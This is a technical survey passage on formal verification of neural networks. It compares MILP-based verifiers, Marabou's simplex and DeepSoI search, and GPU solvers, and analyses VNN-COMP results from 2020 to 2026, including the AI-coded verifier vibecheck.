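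Marabou has a similar option, selected with the flag `--milp`. It simplifies the query, tightens the bounds by propagating them through the network, and encodes what remains for Gurobi. Wu and colleagues added this mode because Gurobi and Marabou's own DeepSoI-based search can have complementary strengths. The encoding is exact for ReLU and other piecewise-linear functions. For smooth functions such as the sigmoid, Marabou can pass on only a relaxation, so Gurobi's solution may be spurious. Marabou can also call Gurobi during its own search to tighten the bounds of individual neurons or to replace its simplex engine.

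### Fewer 0-or-1 variables

Each additional δ can double the search, so researchers have also tried to use fewer of them. Xu, Zhang and Du (2026), in *SART*, observe that some ReLUs in the last hidden layer don't need one. Suppose the output is

y = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂)

and the solver is looking for its maximum. The second ReLU has a minus sign, so the solver will make a₂ as small as the constraints allow. The constraints a₂ ≥ 0 and a₂ ≥ z₂ then guarantee that a₂ = max(0, z₂), and δ₂ is unnecessary. The first ReLU still needs δ₁, because without it the solver would make a₁ too large. When the solver looks for the minimum, the roles are reversed.

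Each neuron therefore needs a 0-or-1 variable for only one of the two bounds, which halves the total. A verifier that needs only one bound may save more or less than half. In the original example both signs are plus and the property concerns the maximum, so the method saves nothing.

The trick doesn't work in earlier layers because their outputs appear in the constraints, not the objective. But a verifier can compute bounds for one layer at a time and treat the layer before it as the last. Xu and colleagues built the verifier LayerABS on this idea. It tries bound propagation first, then an exact encoding of only the last two layers, and encodes the whole network only if that fails.

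They compared it with other verifiers on six fully connected digit classifiers, with 100 images for each and a limit of 2,000 seconds. The table shows how many images timed out. The first column gives the number of hidden layers and the number of neurons in each.

| Network | LayerABS | MIPVerify | Marabou | β-CROWN on a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 50 | 13 | 20 | 48 | 53 |
| 5 × 80 | 17 | 30 | 54 | 51 |
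| 6 × 100 | 17 | 34 | 58 | 49 |
| 9 × 100 | 16 | 33 | 69 | 55 |
| 10 × 80 | 10 | 23 | 55 | 42 |
| 9 × 200 | 25 | 47 | 60 | 41 |

These results support the claim that MILP is hard to beat on small networks. Even the older MIPVerify had fewer timeouts than Marabou on all six networks and fewer than β-CROWN on five. The comparison is somewhat unfair to β-CROWN, though. Xu and colleagues ran it with default settings, and it reported no counterexamples, while LayerABS found 12 on the smallest network. An adversarial attack might have found some of those in seconds.

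Most of LayerABS's lead over MIPVerify also seems to come from working in stages rather than from the new encoding. When Xu and colleagues put the standard encoding back into LayerABS, timeouts on the largest network rose only from 25 to 26, while MIPVerify had 47. Tested alone, without bound propagation, the new encoding solved one to six more images per network and cut the mean time on solved images by 10% to 34%. This gain is useful, but seven hard queries on a network with five layers of 100 neurons still took between half an hour and three hours each.

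### Size, licences and sequential search

The main limit is network size, because the linear program for each case grows with the network. In the β-CROWN experiments, the MILP verifier MIPplanet was far behind even on small convolutional networks.

Cost is another obstacle, because Gurobi is a commercial product. Ladner and colleagues list a Gurobi licence as a requirement for α,β-CROWN on certain benchmarks and for NeuralSAT. Tjeng and colleagues found free solvers slower. On the classifier that took Gurobi 3.52 seconds per image, Cbc took 18.92 seconds and GLPK took 35.78, and both left some images undecided. Those figures are for versions from 2018 or earlier.

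The search is also hard to move to a GPU. Solvers usually handle each case with the dual simplex method, which can start from the previous optimum when a branch changes one bound and often needs only a few steps, called pivots. This makes it efficient on a CPU, but each pivot depends on the one before, so a GPU can't run them in parallel.

### Linear programming on GPUs

Newer solvers replace simplex with first-order methods, which repeatedly adjust a trial solution and the multipliers on the constraints. These methods suit GPUs because most of their work is matrix multiplication. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) reports strong results for a solver called PDLP and its GPU versions, although researchers long thought that such methods couldn't reach high accuracy.

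Later versions are faster and better at recognising problems with no solution. This matters for verification because an unsat answer depends on ruling out every case. *cuPDLPx* (Lu, Peng and Yang, 2025) reported a speed-up of seven to eight times over an earlier GPU version on relaxations of standard MILP problems. With preprocessing, its solver also recognised all 334 test problems that were infeasible or unbounded. *H-PDLP* (Lu and Tang, 2026) presented a solver in October that can return a certificate of infeasibility.

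The most direct test on verification problems is in *Batched First-Order Methods for Parallel LP Solving in MIP* (Blin, Gualandi and colleagues, 2026), which used a GPU to tighten bounds by solving two linear programs per variable, thousands in all, as a batch. On 20 neural network verification problems, this took 15 seconds on average, compared with 380 seconds for Gurobi's dual simplex solving the linear programs one at a time. Blin and colleagues equate the mean 25.7-fold speed-up with 26 CPU cores working in perfect parallel, so a large CPU server might come close.

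First-order methods are less accurate, so each new bound also had to be loosened by a safety margin. The procedure improved the bounds of only 59 to 168 of the roughly 1,000 to 1,900 variables per problem, although Gurobi's preprocessing had already tightened them. On most problems in a general MILP collection, simplex on 28 cores was still faster.

Moving the whole search to the GPU is harder. NVIDIA's solver cuOpt still uses simplex on the CPU to solve the linear programs in its main search. *B³-PWL* (Guan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) solved these linear programs on the GPU in batches and was about nine times faster than cuOpt on 43 piecewise-linear problems, but it wasn't tested on neural networks. In October 2026, *PaNGEA* still described a general GPU-native branch-and-bound solver as something for the future.

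Verification may also gain less from GPU solvers than other fields do. Guan and colleagues, whose team includes a developer of α,β-CROWN, point out that loose bounds are often enough for a verifier, while an optimiser needs the precise value. GPU solvers are therefore more likely to help MILP verifiers with their initial bounds than to replace bound propagation on large networks.

Exact linear programming can still be worth using on hard problems, even on a CPU. *Fit-LRP* (2026) verifies safety properties of computer-controlled physical systems, using exact linear programming to optimise only the final linear bound. This greatly reduces the number of subproblems. On some of the hardest queries, the method beats leading GPU verifiers, though it doesn't yet run on a GPU itself.

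## The case for simplex-based SMT solving

Marabou's developers treat verification as a general constraint problem. The user supplies variables and constraints, and the solver looks for values that satisfy every constraint. A network provides most of the constraints, but the user can add others on inputs, outputs or hidden neurons. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the team's description of the tool, which includes a "uniform solving strategy" for each query. The team also wants Marabou to answer questions beyond robustness. Researchers have used it to check a job scheduler for fairness and to find which parts of an input are enough to guarantee a network's answer.

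The case for simplex-based SMT solving has to rest on something other than speed. In *Marabou 2.0*, Wu and colleagues describe the tool as "on par with state-of-the-art verification tools", citing its second place in the 2023 competition. However, they acknowledge in an appendix that there is a clear gap between Marabou and GPU verifiers such as α,β-CROWN, especially on larger networks.

### Bound propagation first, then simplex

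Marabou follows the DPLL(T) scheme. Each search state consists of the original constraints plus the ReLU phases fixed so far. At every new state, Marabou first propagates bounds through the network, by default with the same analysis as CROWN. This may fix more ReLUs or rule out the state. If it does neither, a linear engine looks for a solution to the relaxed constraints. If that solution is spurious, Marabou searches for a better one before it splits on another ReLU.

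Simplex suits this kind of search, as it does in a MILP solver, because neighbouring states differ very little. Marabou gives each ReLU an extra variable, s = a − z, which can't be negative. To fix the ReLU as active, it sets the upper limit of s to 0, so that a = z. To fix it as inactive, it sets the upper limit of a to 0. Neither split adds an equation, so the engine keeps its table of equations and only updates the limits. Wu and colleagues report that this cut the simplex engine's running time by more than half.

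Marabou can also use several processor cores through its split-and-conquer mode, which divides the query into independent parts and assigns them to idle cores. By default, this mode splits the input region if the network has at most ten inputs, and splits on ReLUs otherwise.

Marabou is already a hybrid, since it uses CROWN's bounds, the triangle relaxation and, if the user has a licence, Gurobi. Apart from the hardware, its main difference from α,β-CROWN is that it spends more time on a case that bound propagation fails to settle, whereas α,β-CROWN soon splits the case again.

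### Minimising the ReLU violations

A solution to the relaxed constraints usually violates some of the real ReLUs. Reluplex tried to repair them directly, but changing a value to satisfy a ReLU could break a linear constraint, and repairing that constraint could break the ReLU again. Only a case split could end such a cycle. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (Wu, Zeljić et al., 2022) introduced DeepSoI, which has since replaced Reluplex as Marabou's default.

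DeepSoI measures how far each ReLU is from being satisfied:

E = min(a − z, a).

The first term is the error if the neuron is active, and the second is the error if it is inactive. Inside the triangle relaxation neither term can be negative, so E is zero exactly when a = max(0, z). The sum of E over all ReLUs is the *sum of infeasibilities*. A solution to the relaxed constraints that makes this sum zero is a real counterexample.

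Simplex can't minimise this sum directly, because the "min" makes it nonlinear. But if the solver chooses one of the two terms for each ReLU, the sum becomes linear. With n unstable ReLUs there are 2ⁿ such choices, so DeepSoI samples them:

1. It starts with the choice that the current relaxed solution suggests and minimises the resulting sum.
2. It picks a ReLU at random, switches its term and minimises again.
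3. If the new minimum is no higher, it keeps the switch. If the new minimum is higher by Δ, it keeps the switch with probability e^(−βΔ), where β was 10 in the experiments. An occasional step in the wrong direction helps it escape from dead ends.
4. It stops when the minimum reaches zero or when it has rejected a set number of switches, which was two in the main experiments.

In the two-neuron example, the query asks for an input with y ≥ 2.5. The relaxed constraints have a solution at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where z₁ = z₂ = 1 and a₁ = a₂ = 1.25. Each ReLU is off by 0.25, which gives a total of 0.5. No choice of terms does better:

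- Both active: (a₁ − z₁) + (a₂ − z₂) = y − 2x₁, which is at least 2.5 − 2 = 0.5.
- Only the first active: (a₁ − z₁) + a₂ = y − z₁, which is also at least 0.5. By symmetry, the same holds if only the second is active.
- Both inactive: a₁ + a₂ = y, which is at least 2.5.

The example has only four choices, so DeepSoI could try them all and return unsat without splitting. A real network has too many choices for that, so Marabou splits. In the example, splitting leads to the same three cases as α,β-CROWN's search. All three linear programs contradict y ≥ 2.5, so the result is unsat and DeepSoI saves no work.

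DeepSoI helps more when a counterexample exists. If the query required y ≥ 1.5 instead, the "both active" sum would have a minimum of zero, and simplex would return a real counterexample without splitting. DeepSoI also helps choose splits. Whenever Marabou tries switching a ReLU's term, it records how much the minimum changes, and it later splits on the ReLU with the largest recent average change. This rule is called *pseudo-impact*.

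### The evidence for DeepSoI

Wu and colleagues tested DeepSoI in 2022 on 990 queries, 90 for each of 11 networks. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 queries concerned the robustness of image classifiers. The TaxiNet networks estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a camera image, and the GTSR networks classify traffic signs seen through haze. Each run used one processor thread and had a one-hour limit.

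The table compares DeepSoI (with pseudo-impact) against a plain LP search and Gurobi's MILP solver. The LP search solves the relaxed constraints at each state and splits if the solution is spurious, much like Reluplex without the repairs. Each cell gives the number of queries solved and the total time spent on them.

| Network (ReLUs) | LP search | Gurobi MILP | DeepSoI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 (512) | 47 in 6,892 s | 77 in 19,791 s | 70 in 5,976 s |
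| MNIST 2 (1,024) | 24 in 514 s | 29 in 6,125 s | 31 in 757 s |
| MNIST 3 (1,536) | 21 in 1,609 s | 23 in 957 s | 35 in 8,327 s |
| TaxiNet 1 (688) | 61 in 9,054 s | 90 in 786 s | 89 in 1,390 s |
| TaxiNet 2 (2,048) | 2 in 891 s | 40 in 17,093 s | 71 in 6,889 s |
| TaxiNet 3 (2,752) | 64 in 69,715 s | 89 in 5,058 s | 88 in 2,164 s |
| CIFAR-10 Base (1,226) | 26 in 7,425 s | 76 in 4,316 s | 73 in 16,469 s |
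| CIFAR-10 Wide (4,804) | 18 in 845 s | 38 in 9,879 s | 42 in 8,129 s |
| CIFAR-10 Deep (5,196) | 21 in 3,395 s | 30 in 4,198 s | 51 in 15,056 s |
| GTSR 1 (600) | 90 in 2,435 s | 90 in 2,541 s | 90 in 15,238 s |
| GTSR 2 (2,784) | 90 in 4,456 s | 90 in 23,613 s | 90 in 10,426 s |
| Total | 463 in 107,230 s | 673 in 94,354 s | 730 in 90,822 s |

(The totals are the paper's own, and two of the solved counts differ by one from the sums of their columns.)

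Most of DeepSoI's large gain over LP search comes from minimising the violations. DeepSoI solved 711 queries with the same splitting rule as the LP search, and splitting by pseudo-impact added the other 19. Its lead over Gurobi is smaller and comes mostly from two networks, TaxiNet 2 and CIFAR-10 Deep. Gurobi solved more queries on four of the smaller or easier benchmarks, which fits the view that MILP is hard to beat on small networks.

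These experiments provide little evidence about Marabou's own simplex engine, because Gurobi solved the linear programs in all the main runs. Wu and colleagues used the native engine in one test on 360 queries, varying how many rejected switches were allowed before a split. Raising that number from one to three cut the number of search states on unsat queries from about 12,900 to 6,100. They attribute this to variable bounds that simplex derives as it runs and that later steps can reuse. The effect on time was less clear, with means of 98 seconds for one rejection, 129 for two, 84 for three and 188 for six.

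They also compared DeepSoI with ERAN, a verifier that combines bound propagation with Gurobi and can run on a CPU. The better of two ERAN versions solved 663 queries. It solved more than DeepSoI when the time limit was under 30 seconds, probably because quick splitting works well on easy queries. They left out GPU verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, to keep the hardware comparable, and said they weren't claiming to beat every leading tool.

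When both tools had two threads, DeepSoI's advantage over ERAN came mainly from queries with counterexamples. That advantage would matter less if ordinary adversarial attacks could find the same counterexamples, so Wu and colleagues compared DeepSoI with AutoAttack, a strong attack program. They ran AutoAttack on 120 cases with the digit classifiers, then used DeepSoI to look for smaller perturbations that still fooled the network. DeepSoI found one in 53% of cases, on average 26% smaller than AutoAttack's, which shows that it can find counterexamples a strong attack misses.

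### From version 1 to version 2

DeepSoI was one of several changes in Marabou 2.0. The developers also made a slow preprocessing step about 60 times faster and changed how the program saves and restores its state when it backtracks. Wu and colleagues compared Marabou 2.0 with an early version of Marabou on 745 queries from four applications, with one core and one hour per query. No part of Marabou 2.0 used an external solver in this comparison, so it tests the native engine.

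Marabou 2.0 was at least twice as fast as the early version of Marabou on 428 queries, and at least ten times as fast on 263 of those. Median peak memory use fell from 604 MB to 57 MB. For one robot controller, the early version timed out on all five queries, and Marabou 2.0 proved them in 6 to 14 minutes. Marabou 2.0 was slower on a few queries with counterexamples, including one that went from 0.4 to 36 seconds. These gains over the early version are substantial, but they don't measure how Marabou compares with other verifiers.

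### Development since 2024

In 2024 the Marabou team planned to add clause learning, reuse of work between similar queries, and GPU support for bound propagation. Researchers have since built the first two on top of Marabou. GPU support still seems to be missing, since Davis and colleagues described Marabou as a CPU-based verifier in 2026.

When a case is unsat, clause learning finds the ReLU phases responsible and excludes that combination from the rest of the search, much as BICCOS does with cuts. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) suggested finding these phases in the proof that the case is unsat. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) does this by connecting Marabou to the SAT solver CaDiCaL. If Marabou has fixed the phases of ten ReLUs but the proof uses only two of them, PICID can exclude every case with those two phases, whatever the other eight are.

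On 180 queries from ACAS Xu, the benchmark that made the simplex approach known, the proof-producing version of Marabou solved 127 and PICID solved 137, with a limit of 90 minutes per query. PICID solved 155 with 16 cores, but NeuralSAT solved all 180. Isac and colleagues acknowledge that PICID doesn't scale as well as the leading verifiers. They say it leaves out symbolic bound propagation because proofs of those steps are hard to produce.

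*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis et al., 2026) shows how to reuse such learned conflicts in later queries. In the two-neuron example, Marabou derives that y ≥ 2.5 is impossible when the first neuron is inactive. This remains true for any smaller region inside the original one, so a later query on a smaller square there can skip that case. The conflict may not hold on a larger region. For example, if both inputs range over [−2, 2], the input (2, −2) gives z₁ = 0 and y = 4.

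The method helps when a task produces many related queries, such as finding the largest ε for which a network is robust, where each query tries a different ε. On 1,000 digit images, reuse raised the number of completed searches from 160 to 185 and cut the mean time from 316 to 234 seconds. On 491 queries about a spacecraft docking controller, where the verifier repeatedly split the input region, reuse cut the mean time from 84 to 44 seconds. It made little difference to the final result for explanations of traffic-sign classifications. Elsaleh and colleagues note that any branch-and-bound verifier could use the technique, so it isn't an advantage of simplex itself.

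Other work suggests that Marabou's splitting rules could be improved. In *Learning to Split*, Swisa and Katz (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a program to choose the splits. On 170 ACAS Xu queries, Marabou timed out on 63 with pseudo-impact, 27 and 25 with two older rules, and 23 with the learned rule. Training took about two hours. The learned rule was only slightly better than the older ones, but pseudo-impact did surprisingly badly, given that it had looked like the best choice in the 2022 experiments. Using the same strategy for every problem may therefore be convenient but not always best.

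The lookahead method of Davis and colleagues, which tries several splits before choosing one, also helped Marabou more on some problems than on others. On 235 queries about patterns of neuron activity, it raised the number solved with one of the older rules from 30 to 47. On 120 queries about networks in computer systems, it raised the number solved with pseudo-impact from 82 to 94. On the three larger digit classifiers, the count never changed by more than six out of 500.

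Marabou is still available as open-source code and as a Python package. Omri Isac, one of its developers, taught a workshop on it in July 2026, and his slides, *Verification of DNNs with Marabou* (Isac, 2026), describe the Python documentation as outdated. The team's 2023 and 2024 competition entries list the same version of the code. Recent work has gone into research extensions, and the 2023 and 2024 results don't measure the effect of that work.

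### Four claims about the SMT design

The argument for Marabou comes down to disjunction, generality, proofs and exactness, and each needs testing against what rival tools can do.

A ReLU is a disjunction because it is either active or inactive, so a solver that splits on ReLUs can treat any other disjunction in the same way. Robustness for a ten-class network involves a disjunction, because a counterexample may favour any of the nine wrong classes. Marabou accepts disjunctions as constraints and can search them together with the ReLUs. However, any verifier can run nine separate queries instead, and PICID does this because it doesn't yet support disjunctions directly. Supporting them directly is an advantage only if a joint search is faster or can express properties that separate queries can't.

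Marabou can handle many kinds of query. Wu and colleagues list more than ten types of nonlinear constraint that it supports, and a query can link several networks or several copies of one. The user can even enter a network as a plain list of constraints, and Marabou will try to work out the network's layers so that it can propagate bounds. The support is uneven, though, because Marabou has only relaxations for softmax and the product of two variables.

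Simplex is well suited to producing proofs. When a linear program has no solution, the solver can return multipliers that combine its equations into one that no values within the variables' bounds can satisfy. A separate program can check this with simple arithmetic. But a full proof needs these multipliers for every case that isn't split further, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the number of splits can grow exponentially. Isac also notes that the proof option in standard Marabou doesn't work with the split-and-conquer search mode.

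Simplex is called exact because it solves each linear program to its optimum, whereas α,β-CROWN stops after a limited number of gradient steps. Simplex also needs only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so a solver can run it on exact fractions, as general SMT solvers do. Marabou uses rounded arithmetic, which is faster. PICID switches to arbitrary-precision numbers when it translates proofs, but the search that produces those proofs still uses rounded numbers.

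## How the tools have ranked in the annual competition

In most of the experiments described so far, developers tested their own tools and chose the networks, time limits and rivals. VNN-COMP tests speed and scale more fairly because its organisers run every entrant on the same queries. Marabou's best result was second place in 2023. In 2024 it answered 1,394 queries correctly, compared with 2,285 for α,β-CROWN, and Marabou hasn't appeared in the rankings since. However, a tool's rank depends heavily on how the competition awards points and which benchmarks it includes.

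### The rules

A VNN-COMP benchmark is a set of related queries, such as 200 robustness properties of two image classifiers. Research groups and companies propose the benchmarks and set a time limit for each query. A benchmark's limits should add up to no more than six hours (two benchmarks exceeded this in 2026), so most limits are short. The limit is 100 seconds for an image in the cifar100 benchmark and 20 seconds for a query in safenlp, whose small networks classify sentences.

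The organisers rent the machines from Amazon, and each team chooses one of three types. One has 64 virtual CPUs and no GPU, one has 32 virtual CPUs and a GPU with 24 GB of memory, and one has 8 virtual CPUs and a GPU with 16 GB. They cost about the same, roughly three dollars an hour in 2022 according to Brix and colleagues. The competition therefore compares the tools at similar hardware cost, not on identical hardware. In 2023 and 2024, Marabou ran on the 64-CPU machine and α,β-CROWN on the one with the larger GPU.

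For each query, a tool receives

- 10 points for a correct answer, whether sat or unsat;
- −150 points for a wrong answer;
- nothing for a timeout, a crash or "unknown".

Nobody knows the answer to most queries in advance, so when two tools disagree, the organisers check the counterexample from the tool that answered sat. They count the unsat answer as wrong if the counterexample is valid, and otherwise count the sat answer as wrong.

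The organisers then turn the points for each benchmark into a score:

benchmark score = 100 × (the tool's points) / (the best tool's points).

A tool with a negative total gets 0. On ACAS Xu in 2024, for example, Marabou gave 179 correct answers and one wrong one, for a total of 1,790 − 150 = 1,640 points. α,β-CROWN earned the maximum of 1,860, so Marabou's score was 88.2. Without the wrong answer, it would have been 96.2.

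The final score is the sum of the benchmark scores, so every benchmark counts equally, however many queries it contains. In 2024 the smallest benchmark, cgan, had 21 queries and the largest, safenlp, had 1,080, so one correct answer added 4.8 points to the final score on cgan and 0.09 on safenlp. Weighting every query equally would also be a problem, because safenlp alone made up 45% of the queries.

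Tools must answer within the time limit but earn no extra points for speed. In 2021 the two fastest tools on each query received bonus points. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023) report in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* that the organisers dropped the bonus in 2023 and raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 100 points to 150. Both changes were still in force in 2026.

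Since 2024, the entrants have voted on the benchmarks. The benchmarks that at least half of them choose form the regular track, which determines the rankings. The rest go into an extended track, which is scored separately. In 2023, only Marabou and α,β-CROWN entered all ten scored benchmarks. In 2024, four of those ten moved to the extended track, where Marabou didn't compete.

### Places from 2020 to 2026

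Final scores from different years aren't comparable, because the maximum is 100 times the number of benchmarks, which varies by year. The table gives each tool's place, with the scores for 2024 and 2026 in brackets.

| Year | Tools ranked | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | MILP verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | no ranking | not entered | not entered | MIPVerify, Venus |
| 2021 | 12 | 1st | 5th | Venus, 7th |
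| 2022 | 11 | 1st | 7th | none |
| 2023 | 7 | 1st | 2nd | none |
| 2024 | 8 | 1st (1200.0) | 3rd, or 4th after corrections (751.0) | none |
| 2025 | 7 | 1st | not listed | none |
| 2026 | 13 | 1st (2344.0) | not listed | none |

The first competition was friendly and had no winner. Its eight teams used their own computers, which had 4 to 40 CPUs and 16 to 756 GB of memory, so their running times weren't comparable.

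The last column includes only tools that rely mainly on mixed-integer programming (MILP). MIPVerify entered once, in the unranked year, and Venus, from Imperial College London, left after 2021, so the rankings don't show how a pure MILP verifier would do today. Some other entries used MILP in part. ERAN, which relies partly on Gurobi, finished around third in 2021, and α,β-CROWN's winning entries have included its MILP mode since at least 2023.

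Marabou rose from seventh in 2022 to second in 2023 partly because four of the six tools that had finished ahead of it did not return. The two that did were α,β-CROWN and nnenum, a CPU-based verifier from Stony Brook University that had finished fourth in 2022. In 2023 Marabou beat nnenum and the newcomers PyRAT and NeuralSAT. Covering all ten benchmarks probably helped Marabou too, since nnenum entered only six and PyRAT eight.

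In the official 2024 ranking, Marabou scored 751.0 and came third, behind α,β-CROWN and PyRAT. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, scored 1000.8. NeuralSAT scored 0 because it wrote its sat answers in a slightly different format from the one the scoring program required, and the organisers counted 281 of its answers as wrong. Brix and colleagues also published a corrected ranking, in which NeuralSAT scores 1113.1 and comes second. Marabou keeps its score but drops to fourth. NeuralSAT uses DPLL(T) and clause learning, so in the corrected ranking a tool with an SMT-style search finishes much closer to the top than Marabou does.

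Marabou wasn't ranked in 2025 or 2026. Kaulen and colleagues mention that eight teams submitted tools in 2025 and that one withdrew during the evaluation, but this doesn't explain Marabou's absence. Haoze Wu, who was on the Marabou team in 2023 and 2024, stayed involved in the competition as a co-author of the reports on both later years. The benchmark dist_shift, which the Marabou team proposed, was still in use in 2026.

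### Marabou against α,β-CROWN in 2024

The 2024 results by benchmark are the most recent competition evidence about Marabou. In the table, "30 + 32" means 30 properties proved and 32 counterexamples found. The number of inputs is the effective input dimension that Brix and colleagues list.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Queries | Marabou | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| collins_rul_cnn | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 | 30 + 32 = 62 | 30 + 32 = 62 |
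| linearizenn | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 59 + 1 = 60 | 59 + 1 = 60 |
| cora | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 180 | 22 + 134 = 156 | 24 + 134 = 158 |
| dist_shift | 342,000–855,000 | 792 | 72 | 62 + 7 = 69 | 63 + 8 = 71 |
| acasxu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 134 + 45 = 179 | 139 + 47 = 186 |
| tllverifybench | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 | 13 + 17 = 30 | 15 + 17 = 32 |
| safenlp | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 300 + 375 = 675 | 421 + 659 = 1,080 |
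| cgan | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 | 0 + 13 = 13 | 8 + 13 = 21 |
| metaroom | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 46 + 7 = 53 | 91 + 7 = 98 |
| tinyimagenet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 0 + 43 = 43 | 131 + 43 = 174 |
| cifar100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 0 + 30 = 30 | 117 + 32 = 149 |
| nn4sys | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 194 | 24 + 0 = 24 | 194 + 0 = 194 |

The two tools are level or close on the first six benchmarks. These benchmarks include networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts (collins_rul_cnn), a controller that steers an aircraft on a taxiway (linearizenn) and a digit classifier tested on sheared images (dist_shift). Marabou scored 0 on safenlp because the organisers also rejected 402 of its answers, but even full marks there would have left it in third place. Marabou is far behind on the last four benchmarks.

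Outside the safenlp benchmark, Marabou trailed α,β-CROWN almost entirely in proofs. Marabou found 329 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 334, so a user who mainly wanted to find faults in a network would hardly have noticed a difference. But Marabou proved only 390 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 871. On tinyimagenet, which uses a large image classifier, both tools found 43 counterexamples, but Marabou proved no properties.

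Network size explains part of the pattern. Of the six benchmarks on which the tools are close, five use only networks with at most about 1.1 million parameters. The sixth, tllverifybench, includes much larger networks, but they have only two inputs and most of their weights are zero. Marabou produces few proofs on the image benchmarks with several million parameters and on cgan, whose networks generate and then judge images, and some of which have tens of millions of parameters.

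The number of inputs is a poorer guide to Marabou's performance. Some cora networks have 3,072 inputs, as many as those in cifar100, and Marabou almost matched α,β-CROWN on cora. The nn4sys networks, whose tasks include predicting where a record sits in a database, have at most 308 inputs and some are small, yet Marabou solved only 24 of the 194 queries. Every tool except α,β-CROWN did poorly on nn4sys. PyRAT solved 53 queries and nnenum solved 22.

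The α,β-CROWN team had proposed nn4sys, cifar100 and tinyimagenet, three of the four benchmarks on which Marabou was furthest behind. To make the two image benchmarks harder, the team removed images that plain CROWN could prove robust. Marabou starts with the same kind of analysis, so this filter probably removed the properties it had the best chance of proving. Marabou's zero on these two benchmarks means that its search added no proofs within 100 seconds, but it might still be able to prove easier properties of networks this size. PyRAT, on the same type of CPU machine, proved 67 properties on cifar100 and 48 on tinyimagenet.

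A tool from the 2026 competition helps to show which benchmarks really test the search. Konstantin Kaulen entered SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier that runs an adversarial attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and gives up if none of them settles the query. It never splits a case. Ladner and colleagues report its results on later editions of three of the benchmarks above:

- On cora it proved 21 properties, one fewer than Marabou had in 2024. Marabou's close result there says little about its search, because most of the queries that anyone can solve don't need one.
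- On acasxu it proved 54, compared with Marabou's 134. Here splitting makes a large difference, and Marabou does it well enough to come within five proofs of α,β-CROWN.
- On cifar100 it proved none and found 33 counterexamples, so this very simple tool did about as well as Marabou.

On ACAS Xu, α,β-CROWN took about seven seconds to start and Marabou about one, so Marabou answered many queries with counterexamples before α,β-CROWN had begun. α,β-CROWN was faster on harder queries. In one case it found a counterexample after 7.5 seconds, including startup, while Marabou ran out of time. Nnenum, which like Marabou used only CPUs, was often faster than both. It settled the first query in 1.5 seconds, compared with 8.1 for Marabou and 9.9 for α,β-CROWN, and solved 185 of the 186 queries.

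### The 2026 competition and vibecheck

The 2026 competition was about twice as large, with 24 benchmarks and 3,373 queries in the regular track. The table shows the four leading tools and three others for comparison.

| Tool | Place | Score | Proved | Counterexamples | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| vibecheck | 2 | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
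| PyRAT | 3 | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| nnenum | 11 | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 12 | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |

All four leaders used a GPU. PyRAT had still run on the CPU machine in 2025, when it also came third.

The surprise was vibecheck. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They describe it as "vibe-coded", a term for software that an AI model writes from a person's instructions. It combines bound propagation, slopes tuned as in α-CROWN, MILP solving and a branch-and-bound search on the GPU, along with two methods that track the set of values each layer can produce. Like α,β-CROWN, it uses Gurobi.

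In its first year, vibecheck reached 97% of the winner's score. It solved every query on acasxu and matched α,β-CROWN on collins_rul_cnn, cora and cgan. On cifar100 it solved 158 queries and α,β-CROWN solved 160. The clearest gap was on Kaulen's set of hard robustness properties, where α,β-CROWN solved 38 of 60 queries, vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. (Kaulen had chosen those queries by how long α,β-CROWN took on them, so they don't represent what other methods find hard.)

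Nnenum comes from the same university group, which has entered it every year since 2020. It solved 1,378 queries in 2026, less than half as many as vibecheck. Nnenum runs on CPUs and took part in about half as many benchmarks, so the comparison isn't a clean test of AI-written code. Even so, vibecheck's result suggests that years of engineering by a large team, which until recently could explain α,β-CROWN's lead, no longer give a lasting advantage. The main methods are public, and most of the benchmarks had appeared in earlier years, so a new team could test its code against them. It is less clear how well vibecheck works on unfamiliar networks.

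The GPU support that Marabou's team had planned may now take months to build instead of years. Nobody has yet shown this, and adding a fast bounding method to an existing solver may be harder than writing a new solver.

### What the ranking doesn't measure

The competition awards points for unsat answers without checking any proof. An unsat answer counts as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs, searches for the extreme outputs and answers unsat if none of the outputs it finds breaks the property. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". On acasxu, it still earned full points for 115 unsat answers, with no penalties, and finished ahead of four other tools.

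The rule is especially weak on benchmarks with few counterexamples. In 2023 the α,β-CROWN team found that Marabou's entry could wrongly return unsat on vision transformers. The benchmark for those networks excluded every image for which an attack succeeded, so it was badly suited to exposing such errors. Since then the organisers have added benchmarks with known or deliberately hidden counterexamples, but for most unsat answers the only check is that nobody has refuted them.

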